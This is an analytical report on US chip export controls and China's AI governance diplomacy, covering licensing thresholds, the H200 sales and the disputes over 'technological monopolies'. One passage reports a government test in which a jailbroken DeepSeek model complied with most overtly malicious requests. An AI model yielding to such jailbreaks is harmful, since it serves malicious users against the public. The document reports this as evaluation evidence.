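# US chip export controls and AI diplomacy with China: the dispute over "technological monopolies"

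## What China's proposals say and what the United States restricts

Since October 2022, companies have needed a US government licence to supply China with advanced AI chips, the machines that make them and various related services. The Chinese government's proposals for governing AI worldwide object to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that hold back other countries' AI. Analysts disagree over whether the licensing rules make the two countries less likely to cooperate on the dangers of AI, partly because they interpret China's complaint differently.

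Companies train and run large AI models on thousands of specialised processors working together. Nvidia, a Californian firm, designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them with equipment from American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers. Because nearly every advanced chip is made using American software and machinery, the United States can apply its export law even to chips that never enter the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Its licence requirements for China ("the chip controls") have changed every year since 2022.

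### The Chinese texts

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (GAIGI), China's statement of principles, on 18 October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Many of its principles would be familiar to European or American regulators, including risk-based testing, privacy, human control and safeguards against bias. Its complaint about restrictions on AI development takes up two sentences in a paragraph on every country's equal right to develop AI. In the official English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs states that China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the AI supply chain "through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". "Unilateral coercive measures" is a United Nations term for sanctions that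 a state imposes without the Security Council's authority.

This monopoly critique is harsher in Chinese. China (2025) submitted the Chinese originals of its AI proposals to a UN panel on science and technology. The original GAIGI uses 恶意 ("maliciously") twice, once about obstructing other countries' AI and once about cutting off the supply chain. The English version omits the word both times and uses "disrupt" where the Chinese verb, 阻断, is closer to "cut off". Neither version mentions chips or the United States.

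The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), which China published at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, is much milder. The words "monopoly" and "blockade" do not appear in its thirteen points. The nearest phrase is a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers", in a list of ways to encourage innovation. The Chinese text has the same phrase (降低和消除技术壁垒) and also lacks the words for monopoly (垄断) and blockade (封锁), so translation does not explain the difference this time. The plan mentions chips once, when it recommends low-power ones to save energy. It calls for the open flow of only "non-sensitive" technology, which leaves each government free to decide what is sensitive. That is a concession of sorts, because every export control rests on such a judgement. The language had begun to soften a year earlier, in the Shanghai Declaration of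 July 2024, which called for countries to "avoid technical barriers" and distribute AI infrastructure fairly.

Li Qiang, China's premier, returned to the complaint in his speech opening the conference that issued the plan. He said that key resources lay with a few countries and companies, and that "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" would make AI "an exclusive game" for them, in Bloomberg's translation, published by TechCentral. AFP's report in eNCA, *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*, has "blockage" in place of "restrictions" and adds that Li named an insufficient supply of computing power and chips as a bottleneck. *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025), the English account from the state news agency Xinhua, omits the monopoly sentence and focuses on sharing and consensus.

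The sharp wording appeared in the speech but not in the plan that the speech launched the same day, most likely because the two had different audiences. The plan calls on "all parties" to act, and a government on good terms with Washington can endorse it without taking sides. The premier was speaking for his own country, and GAIGI was also a national statement. This is an inference from the pattern, and the drafters may have had other motives. Less than two weeks before the speech, the United States had allowed one of Nvidia's chips back into China.

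Xi addressed the conference on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he urged countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and said that AI should be no "solo performance by a single country", but he did not mention monopolies. The first remark came in the part of the speech on safety, straight after a demand that AI always remain under human control. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the move from one to the other is less abrupt than it looks in English. China's objection had shifted slightly since GAIGI, from what some states do to others' AI to the reason they give for doing it.

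The day before Xi spoke, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China had proposed in July 2025. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia among the founders and gives Shanghai as the headquarters. Eight more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

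WAICO's founding treaty would be the most formal place for China to make its monopoly critique, but the account of its main articles by the legal scholar Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) includes no clause on monopolies, coercive measures or export controls. The closest provision is Article 2, which commits members to building an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI. The treaty also aims to widen access to the technology, develop a common response to its risks, and align national rules and technical standards. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI, which excludes the military uses that Washington gives as a reason for its controls. The treaty needs only three ratifications to enter into force.

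China's ambassador to the UN used a phrase close to Article 2's "non-discriminatory" in a July 2023 speech that also attacked rich countries' "exclusive small clubs", and the Foreign Ministry used it again in January 2025 while condemning new American chip rules. Diplomats who remembered those statements could read Article 2 as repeating that complaint, but others would find nothing in it to object to.

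### The chip controls

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS also restricted equipment for making advanced chips in China and required Americans to get a licence before helping with such production.

BIS later named its measure of computing power total processing performance (TPP). To find it, one takes the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, and multiplies by the bit length, meaning the number of binary digits in each value the chip works on. Nvidia's A100, then the workhorse of AI training, performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

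312 × 16 = 4,992

This is just over the threshold. The A100 does twice as many operations with 8-bit values, but 624 × 8 is also 4,992, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a different precision. Communication speed was easier to adjust, so Nvidia released the A800, an A100 with slower links, and sold it in China without a licence.

On 17 October 2023 BIS closed that gap. It dropped the test of link speed, so that 4,800 TPP was enough by itself to restrict a chip, and added a test of "performance density" (TPP divided by the area of the chip) to stop buyers from reaching the same total with many small, powerful chips. It also created a lower tier, which for most designs began at 2,400 TPP. Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second and so scores 148 × 16 = 2,368 TPP, just under the lower tier. The H20 can still be worth buying despite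 its low score because it has a large and very fast memory, which TPP does not count but which matters a good deal when a company runs a finished model for its users.

The next round of controls came in December 2024, when BIS began to require licences for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. It also restricted more types of chipmaking tools and added some 140 organisations, most of them Chinese, to its trade blacklist.

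In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to extend the chip export controls worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into tiers, with few limits for close allies, quotas for most others and a ban for China. It would also have controlled some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the formal repeal did not come until November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes uncertainty in the months between about which parts still applied.

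Policy on individual chips swung more sharply. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which stopped sales. In July it let them resume, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25 per cent share for the US government. BIS turned this into a rule in January 2026, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips under 21,000 TPP and within a limit on memory speed. The H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold that covered the A100 and nearly seven times the H20's score.

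The latest change is a rule against Chinese companies renting, in third countries, chips that they could not lawfully import. BIS filed it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Such rentals had been possible because BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power is not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions on "super intelligence", the term that the Trump administration has used for AI since September 2026, and stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the drafting.

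The rule still regulates chip sales. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster confirms the figure and adds that linked data centres count as one. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824), or some 2,400 A100s. This is well below frontier scale, since the largest American AI companies train models on clusters of 100,000 or more chips. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

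BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it sees a risk that buyers there will pass them on. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are largely exempt. At least two of the five countries, Indonesia and Brazil, are founding members of WAICO, though nothing suggests that BIS chose them for that reason. The rule treats a Brazilian company's data centre in Brazil differently from an American company's, which is discriminatory in the plain sense of WAICO's Article 2, whatever the rule's security merits.

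### Whom the complaint targets

The best evidence that China has the chip controls in mind comes from its Foreign Ministry. Xinhua's *China says to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions* (2025) reports that ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about the diffusion rule's limits on AI chips and model parameters on 14 January 2025, a day after the Biden administration announced the rule. He cited GAIGI as proof of China's good faith and accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls "in order to maliciously keep down China", in China Daily's wording. Xi would also use the word "overstretching" eighteen months later, while the English version of GAIGI omits "maliciously". Guo spoke fifteen months after GAIGI appeared, so his answer is evidence of how China uses the document and only indirectly of what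 its drafters meant.

Some analysts and reporters outside China support this reading. The clearest early statement is *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a guest column by Sihao Huang, then a doctoral student at Oxford, from the weeks after GAIGI's release. It called the ambassador's "small clubs" speech a "thinly veiled attack on the United States" and said outright that the speech referred to American semiconductor controls. Huang saw GAIGI as part of the same effort to fight back against restrictions on China's chip industry and frontier AI. News agencies have been more careful. Bloomberg noted that Li named no country in 2025, then reminded readers that Chinese officials had been attacking the limits on Nvidia's exports. The Associated Press went further in 2026. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) appeared under a headline in which Xi "chides"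 the United States for its curbs on sharing technology. It also quoted George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, who called WAICO China's answer to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain framework, and interpreted Xi's message as saying that China would not let America have a monopoly of AI.

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador, gave the "small clubs" speech to the Security Council on 18 July 2023, three months before GAIGI. According to the official United Nations record, he said that "certain developed countries" were seeking technological hegemony, building exclusive clubs, maliciously obstructing others' development and creating technological barriers. Huang's translation has "a certain developed country", which makes the United States the obvious target. The plural could also include its allies, and by then the Netherlands and Japan had announced their own restrictions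 on chipmaking equipment. The American delegate, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, spoke next and did not address the accusation, but countered that no state should use AI "to censor, constrain, repress or disempower people".

Xi announced GAIGI one day after BIS issued the October 2023 rule, but it was probably not a reply to the rule. Zhang's speech that July already contained the language about exclusive groups, malicious obstruction and barriers, and officials could hardly have drafted and cleared a statement of national principles overnight. Huang traces the language back further, to a Foreign Ministry paper that denounced "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development" in November 2022, a month after the first chip rule. That timing fits the idea that the controls provoked the complaint but is far from proof, as China had been protesting against American technology restrictions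 since Washington blacklisted the telecoms company Huawei in 2019.

It is harder to judge how much of the complaint is about chips. "Unilateral coercive measures" that break the AI supply chain is, for diplomatic language, a close description of export controls. "Technological monopolies" is a looser term. Li's worry about "a few enterprises" covers the market power of firms such as Nvidia and OpenAI, and that power would exist without export controls. China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024) reports that Fu Cong, Zhang's successor at the UN, opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" in December 2024. He was discussing who writes the rules, and added that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI. In April 2026 the Foreign Ministry complained of "technological coercion" after American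 accusations about the intellectual property of AI laboratories, as Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reported, and that dispute did not involve hardware.

Specialists who followed the 2026 conference gave chips little attention. The five contributors to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford-hosted discussion, wrote about Xi's new language on losing control of AI, open-source models and China's appeal to developing countries. Kendra Schaefer, of the research firm Trivium China, saw WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way for Chinese AI products to reach poorer countries. On that view, the monopoly critique is partly a sales pitch and would remain useful to Beijing even if Washington lifted every chip control. The controls are very probably among the critique's targets, as the Foreign Ministry came close to saying in January 2025, but China's grievance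 extends beyond them.

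## The case that chip controls undermine cooperation on AI

Beijing's case against the controls is partly about fairness. GAIGI starts from the principle that every country has an equal right to develop AI. Advanced AI needs a great deal of computing power, so a country that cannot buy the hardware can make little use of that right. Countries that accept rules for AI may have to test models, report accidents or, one day, stop training larger models. A government that withholds chips from a rival will struggle to persuade it that such rules are for everyone's safety, because they would also protect that government's own lead. On this view, countries need access to the technology before they can agree on how to govern it.

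Countries made a similar bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for recognition of their right to peaceful nuclear energy. The states that supplied nuclear technology kept controlling the most sensitive exports, so the precedent supports some promise of access but not unrestricted sales.

Chinese scholars apply the argument to both multilateral and bilateral diplomacy. In *China's vision for global AI governance*, Xiao (2026), a vice-dean at Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, focuses mainly on UN forums and developing countries. Xiao counts chip controls among the barriers creating "new digital divides" and warns against using governance for technological containment, but accepts that every country has legitimate security concerns. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition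 and Cooperation* (2026), written by three research assistants after President Trump's visit to Beijing that May, is about bilateral talks. It describes chips as the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity. Outsiders can count licences and deliveries, but they cannot easily check a promise to develop AI safely.

The official reaction to the November 2026 rule on rented computing power was angrier and had less to do with governance. On 17 November, the day after BIS filed the rule, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", China's usual term for applying American law abroad. He also accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the same day that the rule departed from what Trump and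 Xi had agreed. It threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted but asked for a return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry threatened to withdraw from talks on AI risk.

In statements that mention both its complaints and the AI talks, China's Commerce Ministry has asked for more dialogue. In September it accused the United States of pursuing a "computing power monopoly", then offered constructive discussions on equal terms (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In October Washington told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. The ministry demanded that Washington reverse the order and, in the same statement, urged it to make good use of the AI dialogue (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese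 AI companies*, 2026). If Beijing thought the controls had made dialogue pointless, it would probably not keep asking for it. But it may value the talks partly as a place to press its complaints. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Chinese delegation at the first round, in Geneva in 2024, wanted to get export controls lifted.

The fairness argument is also stronger against some agreements than others. Two governments can warn each other about criminals misusing AI without trusting each other's motives, and Fudan University's analysts accept that both countries have an interest in keeping powerful models away from terrorists. A limit on training larger models would be much harder to agree on. The United States would be asking China to stop while China was behind, and Chinese officials who suspected a trap could cite the chip controls as evidence.

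### Why China has bought so few H200s

China has taken few of the H200 chips on offer, which is hard to explain if its grievance is access to hardware. By May 2026 the United States had approved purchases by about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, or about 750,000 in all, but Nvidia had delivered none when Fudan University published its analysis in late May. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

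That summer, ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200 chips each, while Beijing wanted companies to keep the rest of their purchases outside the mainland, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two anonymous sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips but gave no reason. She put sales to China of the chip family that includes the H200 at $2.4 billion for the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

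Those last two figures are hard to reconcile. Even at $25,000 each, a low price for an H200, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold to China, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads US talks with China on AI, blamed "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" as they try to build their own chips. This is misleading about demand, because Chinese companies want the chips badly enough to go through intermediaries. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The obstacle in the autumn was the Chinese government, which AsiaOne reports had not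 yet approved large imports.

Chinese analysts blame the slow chip sales on the American terms. The US government takes a 25 per cent cut, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing, which raises fears that someone could tamper with them or install a backdoor. Analysts at Fudan University argue that accepting these terms would also mean recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain. They say American officials who attribute the slow sales to reluctant buyers have confused effect with cause, and that China will not accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access.

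Beijing can consistently claim a right to buy American chips and refuse a humiliating offer of them, but the terms do not fully explain how it has rationed the chips. The Information reported in July, according to AsiaOne, that officials would let companies buy limited numbers for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and wanted them to favour Chinese processors for running finished models. A government worried mainly about tampering would hardly reserve the suspect chips for its companies' most valuable work. The rationing makes more sense as industrial policy, because it lets in American chips where Chinese ones are weakest and leaves the rest of the market to domestic suppliers. Beijing's objections to the American terms may also be sincere, but if protecting those suppliers is a large part of its motive, a bigger H200 quota would earn Washington little goodwill.

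### China's own export controls

China also restricts exports that other countries depend on. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals whose uses include magnets for electric cars and missiles. Since April 2025 exporters have needed a licence for seven of them. That October China announced controls on five more, and on products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Guo calls this kind of reach over foreign manufacturers long-arm jurisdiction when the United States claims it for chips. China suspended the October measures after trade talks, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months. The April licence requirement remains in force.

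In December 2024 China also banned most sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers use. It suspended the ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, but still forbids sales to American military users. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, who called the extension a sign of goodwill and defended the controls as a way to protect national security and prevent international instability. China announced the extension on 24 November, a week after its Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over the chip rule. On this occasion the new American restriction did not stop Beijing from making a conciliatory gesture, though the extension lasts only two months, so the ban could soon return.

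Beijing's best defence is that it was retaliating. It announced the metals ban on 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory. That makes the charge of hypocrisy less damaging, though it does not excuse the breadth of the rare-earth rules, which affect buyers in countries outside the chip dispute.

Retaliation is a less convincing explanation for the restrictions China is preparing on AI itself. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story published in July, reports that the Commerce Ministry had discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. The discussions covered both closed models and open ones, which anyone can download and run. In October the government formally proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters,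 according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV defended the proposal by distinguishing between using a model and acquiring it. It said that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and that the controls would apply only to transferring the technology or running it on servers abroad. The account added that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

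The distinction is reasonable, and BIS drew a similar one for rented computing power until its November rule. The Chinese draft would not restrict remote use, so Beijing can fairly call its approach more permissive on that point. But a foreign company that can use a Chinese model only through servers in China could lose access whenever Beijing chose. China is rationing H200s to avoid the same kind of dependence on the United States.

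China's own export controls make it difficult for Beijing to argue from an equal right to technology, because China also decides which technologies are too sensitive to share and cites national security. They do not show that the American controls are harmless to cooperation. Beijing can still make a narrower complaint about who decides, how widely the restrictions reach and whether each side treats the other as an equal. Washington could address some of that by negotiating mutual limits on export controls. Developing countries would gain less from such a deal, since both powers might still withhold technology from them.

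### Self-sufficiency and the diplomatic price

Western critics of the controls are more concerned with whether they work. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, calls them "a policy of the past". He argues that Chinese leaders do not want their AI to run on American chips because Washington could exploit the dependence at any time. In his view, they would rather use weaker chips from Huawei and other local firms for a while than depend on the United States permanently, so the controls only help the push for self-sufficiency. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* summarises a similar argument from Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in the November 2026 scandal mentioned in MacCarthy's title. Huang added that American firms lose a huge market.

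This is an argument about cooperation only if the controls also reduce goodwill that the United States could use elsewhere. If they do, the diplomatic harm to Washington continues while the advantage it gets from the controls shrinks.

There is some evidence that the advantage is shrinking. Chinese companies supplied more than 41 per cent of the AI accelerators (processors specialised for AI) shipped within China in 2025, and DeepSeek's V4 model can run on Huawei's chips, according to Fudan University. But the 41 per cent is a share of units, so it does not measure how good the chips were. Washington also blocked sales of the H20 chip made by Nvidia, their main competitor, for about three months that year, so Chinese firms would have gained share whether or not their products improved.

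Prices and orders in late 2026 suggest that the gap still matters. AsiaOne reported that asking prices for H200 servers had roughly tripled in a year, and that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) partly blames the new rule on overseas data centres for delays to flagship models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. But the rule had been in force for only a week, and the article also blames American companies' efforts to stop "distillation", the training of one model on another's outputs, so the rule's own effect is unclear.

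MacCarthy's account of Chinese motives also complicates his conclusion. If Beijing avoids American chips because it fears dependence, it has reason to build its own with or without the controls. When Washington relaxed its policy on the H200, Beijing limited imports, which fits this explanation well. The 2022 restrictions may have created that fear or made it much worse, in which case the critics are right about the controls' past effects. Even then, lifting the controls now would not necessarily slow China's chip development.

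The critics' own work gives less support to the claim that the controls harm diplomacy. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, treat export controls as separate from bilateral talks on AI risk and want to keep them off the agenda. They reject trading better chips for Chinese restraint. In November MacCarthy expected the safety dialogue to survive even though both parties in Congress were moving towards tighter controls. He thinks the policy is futile, but not that it prevents the two governments from discussing dangerous AI.

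If chip controls do undermine cooperation on AI, most of the damage may be to US relations with countries other than China. The November rule singles out five countries for new licences, and their governments could plausibly become more receptive to China's complaint in UN forums or to WAICO, which at least two of them have already joined. As far as the public record shows, however, none of the five has yet changed its position on AI governance because of the rule. The harm to cooperation with China itself may even be shrinking. MLex, a regulatory news service, attributed the absence of chip controls from the May summit partly to Beijing's "reduced urgency" about getting them lifted as its own industry advances. If that is right, China's growing self-sufficiency weakens both the American advantage and the Chinese grievance.

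## The case for keeping the controls while talking to Beijing

Many American supporters of the chip controls also want some diplomacy with China on AI, but they disagree about how much. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, think Washington can restrict chip exports while discussing AI risks with Beijing, and that an American lead makes such talks more productive. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accepts bilateral talks but does not want them to lead to international rules. Much of the Trump administration seems to hold both views, though they rest on different arguments.

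### Shared dangers without shared technology

Governments can cooperate against a danger without giving each other the technology behind it. If American officials learn that criminals are using an AI model to attack banks, they can alert Beijing without exporting chips. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949, but Washington and Moscow still opened a crisis hotline in 1963 and froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers in 1972.

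The Biden administration tried something similar with China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described its technology restrictions as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies with military uses and ordinary trade in the rest. The same administration sent officials to Geneva in May 2024 for the first intergovernmental talks on AI. But the controls expanded, and by January 2025 the administration was proposing to license AI chips worldwide. Sullivan's phrase was meant to reassure Beijing that the controls were narrow, but that September Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, condemned "high fences around a small yard" at the UN Security Council. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* takes this as a clear reference to the export controls.

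Bessent set out the current version of this case in New York on 10 November 2026, the week before the Shenzhen summit. The Express Tribune's *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026) quotes him as saying that Americans should "harbour no illusions" about their differences with China. He still expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later BIS filed its rule on rented computing power. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as protection for "America's lead in the AI race" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Some supporters see no need to justify the controls on diplomatic grounds, and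 Moolenaar's statement did not mention the talks.

Controls are easier to combine with talks when the talks focus on a threat both sides can acknowledge. In May Bessent said the two countries wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Fudan University observed that this moved the discussion away from military rivalry and towards such a threat. Washington restricts chips largely because it fears what China's army and security services would do with them, and Beijing will not treat that as a shared danger. The case for keeping the controls while talking therefore works well for talks on incident warnings and testing methods, but less well for talks on limiting what either state builds.

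### The argument from an American lead

Bessent also believes that the US lead makes talks possible. During the Beijing summit, he told CNBC that staying ahead of China was "of utmost importance" and was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He doubted the two countries would be having discussions if China were ahead.

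Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published the same day, makes a longer version of the argument. It compares a future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones with another in which the two countries are nearly level. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation to secure the American lead. It supports dialogue with Chinese experts on AI safety and considers the prospects "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". Anthropic thinks a big lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade, and give American companies time to test their models. It expects a close race to push companies to release models early and make governments reluctant to regulate.

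Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese laboratories because it competes with them, but its evidence on safety is still useful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test using a common "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese laboratories have more to do on safety, but they do not show that falling further behind would make them do it. Anthropic gives no example of a rival that became more cooperative because it fell further behind.

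Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a large lead makes AI safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites a theoretical model of AI races in which adding more competing teams sometimes reduces the danger. That result is about the number of teams rather than the gap between them, so it supports his doubt only indirectly. He also writes that if Anthropic really wants to work with China on safety, it should admit that tighter chip controls will make this harder, even if they turn out to be worthwhile.

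#### How far ahead is the United States?

The US lead in AI has narrowed in 2026. In April Bessent put it at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research group, measured the performance gap at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year.

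By December the United States had pulled further ahead, though by how much depends on the test. On an index of many benchmarks from the firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Kimi ranks twelfth, down from fourth before the index switched to harder tests in late October, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"; 祁, 2026). 祁, a Chinese entrepreneur, thinks the new tests are fairer because they include more long, difficult work.

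*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, designed for comparisons over time. On that index, a publicly available American model had first matched Kimi's score 93 days before 3 December. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears. American laboratories may also have stronger models that they have not released. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months and attributes it partly to export controls.

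A few months can matter a lot when AI is improving quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that downloadable open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, reach a given length of task about 4.4 months after closed ones. The length that closed models can manage doubles roughly every 5.5 months, so at any moment they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

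If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be about 2.8. A short head start also has defensive uses. Anthropic gave selected partners access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and it reports that this let the makers of Firefox fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

#### Does the lead give Washington leverage?

Such a lead is harder to use in bargaining. The two governments agreed to talk in May and took about four months, longer than Raschka's gap, to agree on an incident channel in September. During a negotiation that long, a Chinese company could match the American model that worried Beijing at the start. Chips give Washington more leverage, because it can grant or withhold them for years.

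Using chips that way would mean linkage, and Beijing would want something in return. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks Washington must be prepared to use threats to win a deal that binds both sides. Such a threat only works if the United States would hold back once China agreed. Anthropic wants to "lock in" the lead, which would leave Beijing with less to gain by agreeing. A lead can also make the country that holds it less willing to compromise. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

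Measuring China's lag in months has a further problem. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) points out that some of the ability of Chinese models comes from smuggled American chips and from distillation. Tilmanr and Schaeffer would rather know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If China depends heavily on American models, its progress would slow too, and the United States could accept limits at less risk than a three-month lead suggests.

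The evidence that the US lead brought China to the talks is thin. The best evidence concerns Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. The analyst plainly feared falling behind. But the model also alarmed American officials and banks, who worried that criminals would use it, so its release a month before the Beijing summit fits equally well with the explanation that shared risk brought China to the talks.

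Events over the summer fit Bessent's theory less well. The gap shrank to a record low in June, yet Beijing agreed in September to a regular dialogue and the incident channel. If Beijing had wanted to talk mainly because it was behind, its interest should have faded, although diplomats plan more than a few months ahead. The Carnegie Endowment also reported that China attended the 2024 Geneva talks partly to get the export controls lifted. The controls may have given Beijing a reason to attend, but a different one from worry about weaker models. For now the claim is mostly Bessent's own inference, and it suited an official who needed to present the talks as a sign of American strength.

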